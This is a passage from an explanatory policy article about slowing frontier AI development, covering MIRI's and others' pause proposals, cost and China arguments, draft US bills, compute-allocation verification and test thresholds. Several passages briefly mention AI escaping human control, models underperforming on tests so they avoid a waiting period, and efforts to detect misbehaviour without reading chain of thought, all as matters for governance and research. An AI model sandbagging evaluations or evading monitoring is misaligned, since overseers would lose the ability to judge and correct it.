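People who want a halt think that even two years would be too little. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI far more capable than people does what they want. With most technologies, engineers can learn from the first accidents, but they might never get that chance if an AI escaped human control. Häggström compares Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop (Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

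The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft international agreement in 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power that anyone could use to train a model, track AI chips, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing, safe AI. The restrictions would last until development could continue without catastrophic risk.

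The AI Futures Project's Plan A centres on a joint US-Chinese system of regulation. Semafor's *View* describes a pause of a couple of years in frontier development, and Axios' *First look* (2026) gives the overall aim as delaying superintelligence until 2040. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race.

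Support for a halt has spread beyond such groups. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. He sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones notes that this view is an outlier even among people who fear such disasters.

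Advocates of a halt disagree about whether a careful company should stop alone. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause, but fears that if the careful companies stop and no agreement follows, only careless ones will remain. thezvi replies that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop (thezvi, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*). Alexander's worry is strongest when rivals are only weeks behind, because stopping alone would give the world almost no extra time.

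### The case against slowing down

A slowdown could cause deaths by delaying cures. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Cancer alone kills about ten million people a year, so if a slowdown delayed a cure by 18 months, 15 million more people might die.

Fifteen million is slightly less than 0.2 per cent of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, a delay with that death toll would be worth it if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller than that, or that a delay would do nothing to reduce it, should oppose the slowdown. For people who put the risk at several per cent, the main question is whether researchers would use the time well.

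The death toll from slowing frontier research could also be much lower than 15 million, since people could still use existing models. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Medical researchers would be able to use existing models more, but some cures may need better ones.

The other main objection is that China would gain. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones. They stay that close partly by learning from American models and methods, and would otherwise be about 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so there is more room for a slowdown than the current gap suggests.

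American companies also have more chips. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates the advantage at about nine to one nationally, and about 3.5 to one between a leading American company and its Chinese counterpart. If the Chinese company has 100 units of computing power, the American company has 350. A 15 per cent cap would leave the American company 52.5 units for capabilities research, while the Chinese company would have 64 if it spent 64 per cent of its computing power on that research. Under these assumptions, the American lead would probably shrink slowly. It could disappear much faster if China pooled its chips in one project, obtained more of them despite export controls, or stole an American model.

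A one-year slowdown therefore looks feasible for the United States even if China doesn't join in. A halt of many years doesn't look feasible without China, which is why Lifland and MIRI want an agreement with China, while Amodei relies more on American action. American officials may also never consider their lead large enough to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the country had to be before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer.

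### Who could enforce a slower pace?

A company can slow down by itself, but it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. OpenAI says its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. An agreement between companies would solve that problem but might be illegal. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, warns that under the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, a court could treat such an agreement as a plot by competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing law on joint research gives them only partial protection. Companies therefore need the government to take part, or Congress to pass an exemption.

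Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had drafted by early that month. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, contains no binding federal safety standards.
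- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to pacing, though requiring approval before release wouldn't by itself slow research inside a company. Most of its measures would also start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028. That would be too late if AI automates its own research during 2027.

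Anthropic's lobbying has not always matched Amodei's essays. The company circulated a draft bill in Congress that leaked in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model. It would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, according to Tech Trenches. Amodei now wants a regulator that can block models earlier. He also wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, while the leaked draft would have overridden some state rules.

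President Trump would also normally have to sign any bill, and in September he rejected a slowdown because, he said, "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports both reactions). The two governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would be useful in an emergency but is far from letting each other's inspectors into data centres.

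OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested such inspections, by an international body like the one for nuclear sites, and a yearly limit on the growth of AI capability. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on the tools that a slowdown would need. They asked only for the option to slow down, so people who disagree about the danger could sign the same letter.

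### What inspectors would have to check

Outsiders currently can't check even Anthropic's measures. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date for the training run, and that Amodei doesn't say who will check the 14-day wait. Anthropic did mention the delay in its October share prospectus, which is some evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement there could have legal consequences.

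Larsen and Dean propose that companies record every job that runs on their chips, classify each one as capabilities research or something else, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every form of pacing, including waiting periods, needs records like these. Without them, a company could obey the rule on the chips that inspectors knew about and break it on the rest.

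Classifying the jobs would cause disputes because some work can make a model both safer and more useful, such as a better method for making it follow instructions. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety. That would close a loophole but also restrict some valuable safety work.

Inspectors enforcing an agreement between countries would also have to find undeclared data centres. Large ones are hard to hide, but reproducing a given level of ability takes less computing power every year, so inspectors would have to keep lowering any limit on computing power and watch research as well as hardware. Fist and Khan want the US government to develop verification technology now, because it will take time to build and would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small.

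### Could tests start and end a slowdown?

Tests could provide the trigger. Fist and Khan in effect suggest an if-then commitment for the whole industry, with thresholds for the kinds of automated research that would be too dangerous. But people can dispute whether a company has passed a threshold, even after an 11-week investigation. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold of compressing two years of progress into one, and Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks, based on her reading of METR's report, that the company has already crossed it. A law would therefore need to name somebody to decide when a threshold has been passed.

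Even a fixed waiting period depends on tests, because it applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities. A company could avoid the wait if models already scored near the maximum on its test, or if its new model underperformed. A cap on computing power doesn't have this problem, since inspectors can count chips without knowing what a model can do. Lifland prefers a cap for now, partly because assessing a model's risks still requires contested judgments.

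Ending a slowdown is harder than starting one, because a single alarming result can justify a slowdown, but developers would need good evidence that the next models were safe to build before they ended it. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it will stay under human control (The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*). OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what models do. Pachocki gives the example of a new way to detect misbehaviour that doesn't depend on reading a model's chain of thought.

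Researchers could check such a method in a contest like the one on sandbagging. Success there would be a better reason to resume than a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, because the models that come after a slowdown will be able to do harm. If nobody develops a method that passes, whoever runs the slowdown will have to either extend it or resume without the evidence, and companies will press to resume as their costs grow. An agreement should therefore state in advance whether the limits remain or expire if the evidence is inconclusive.
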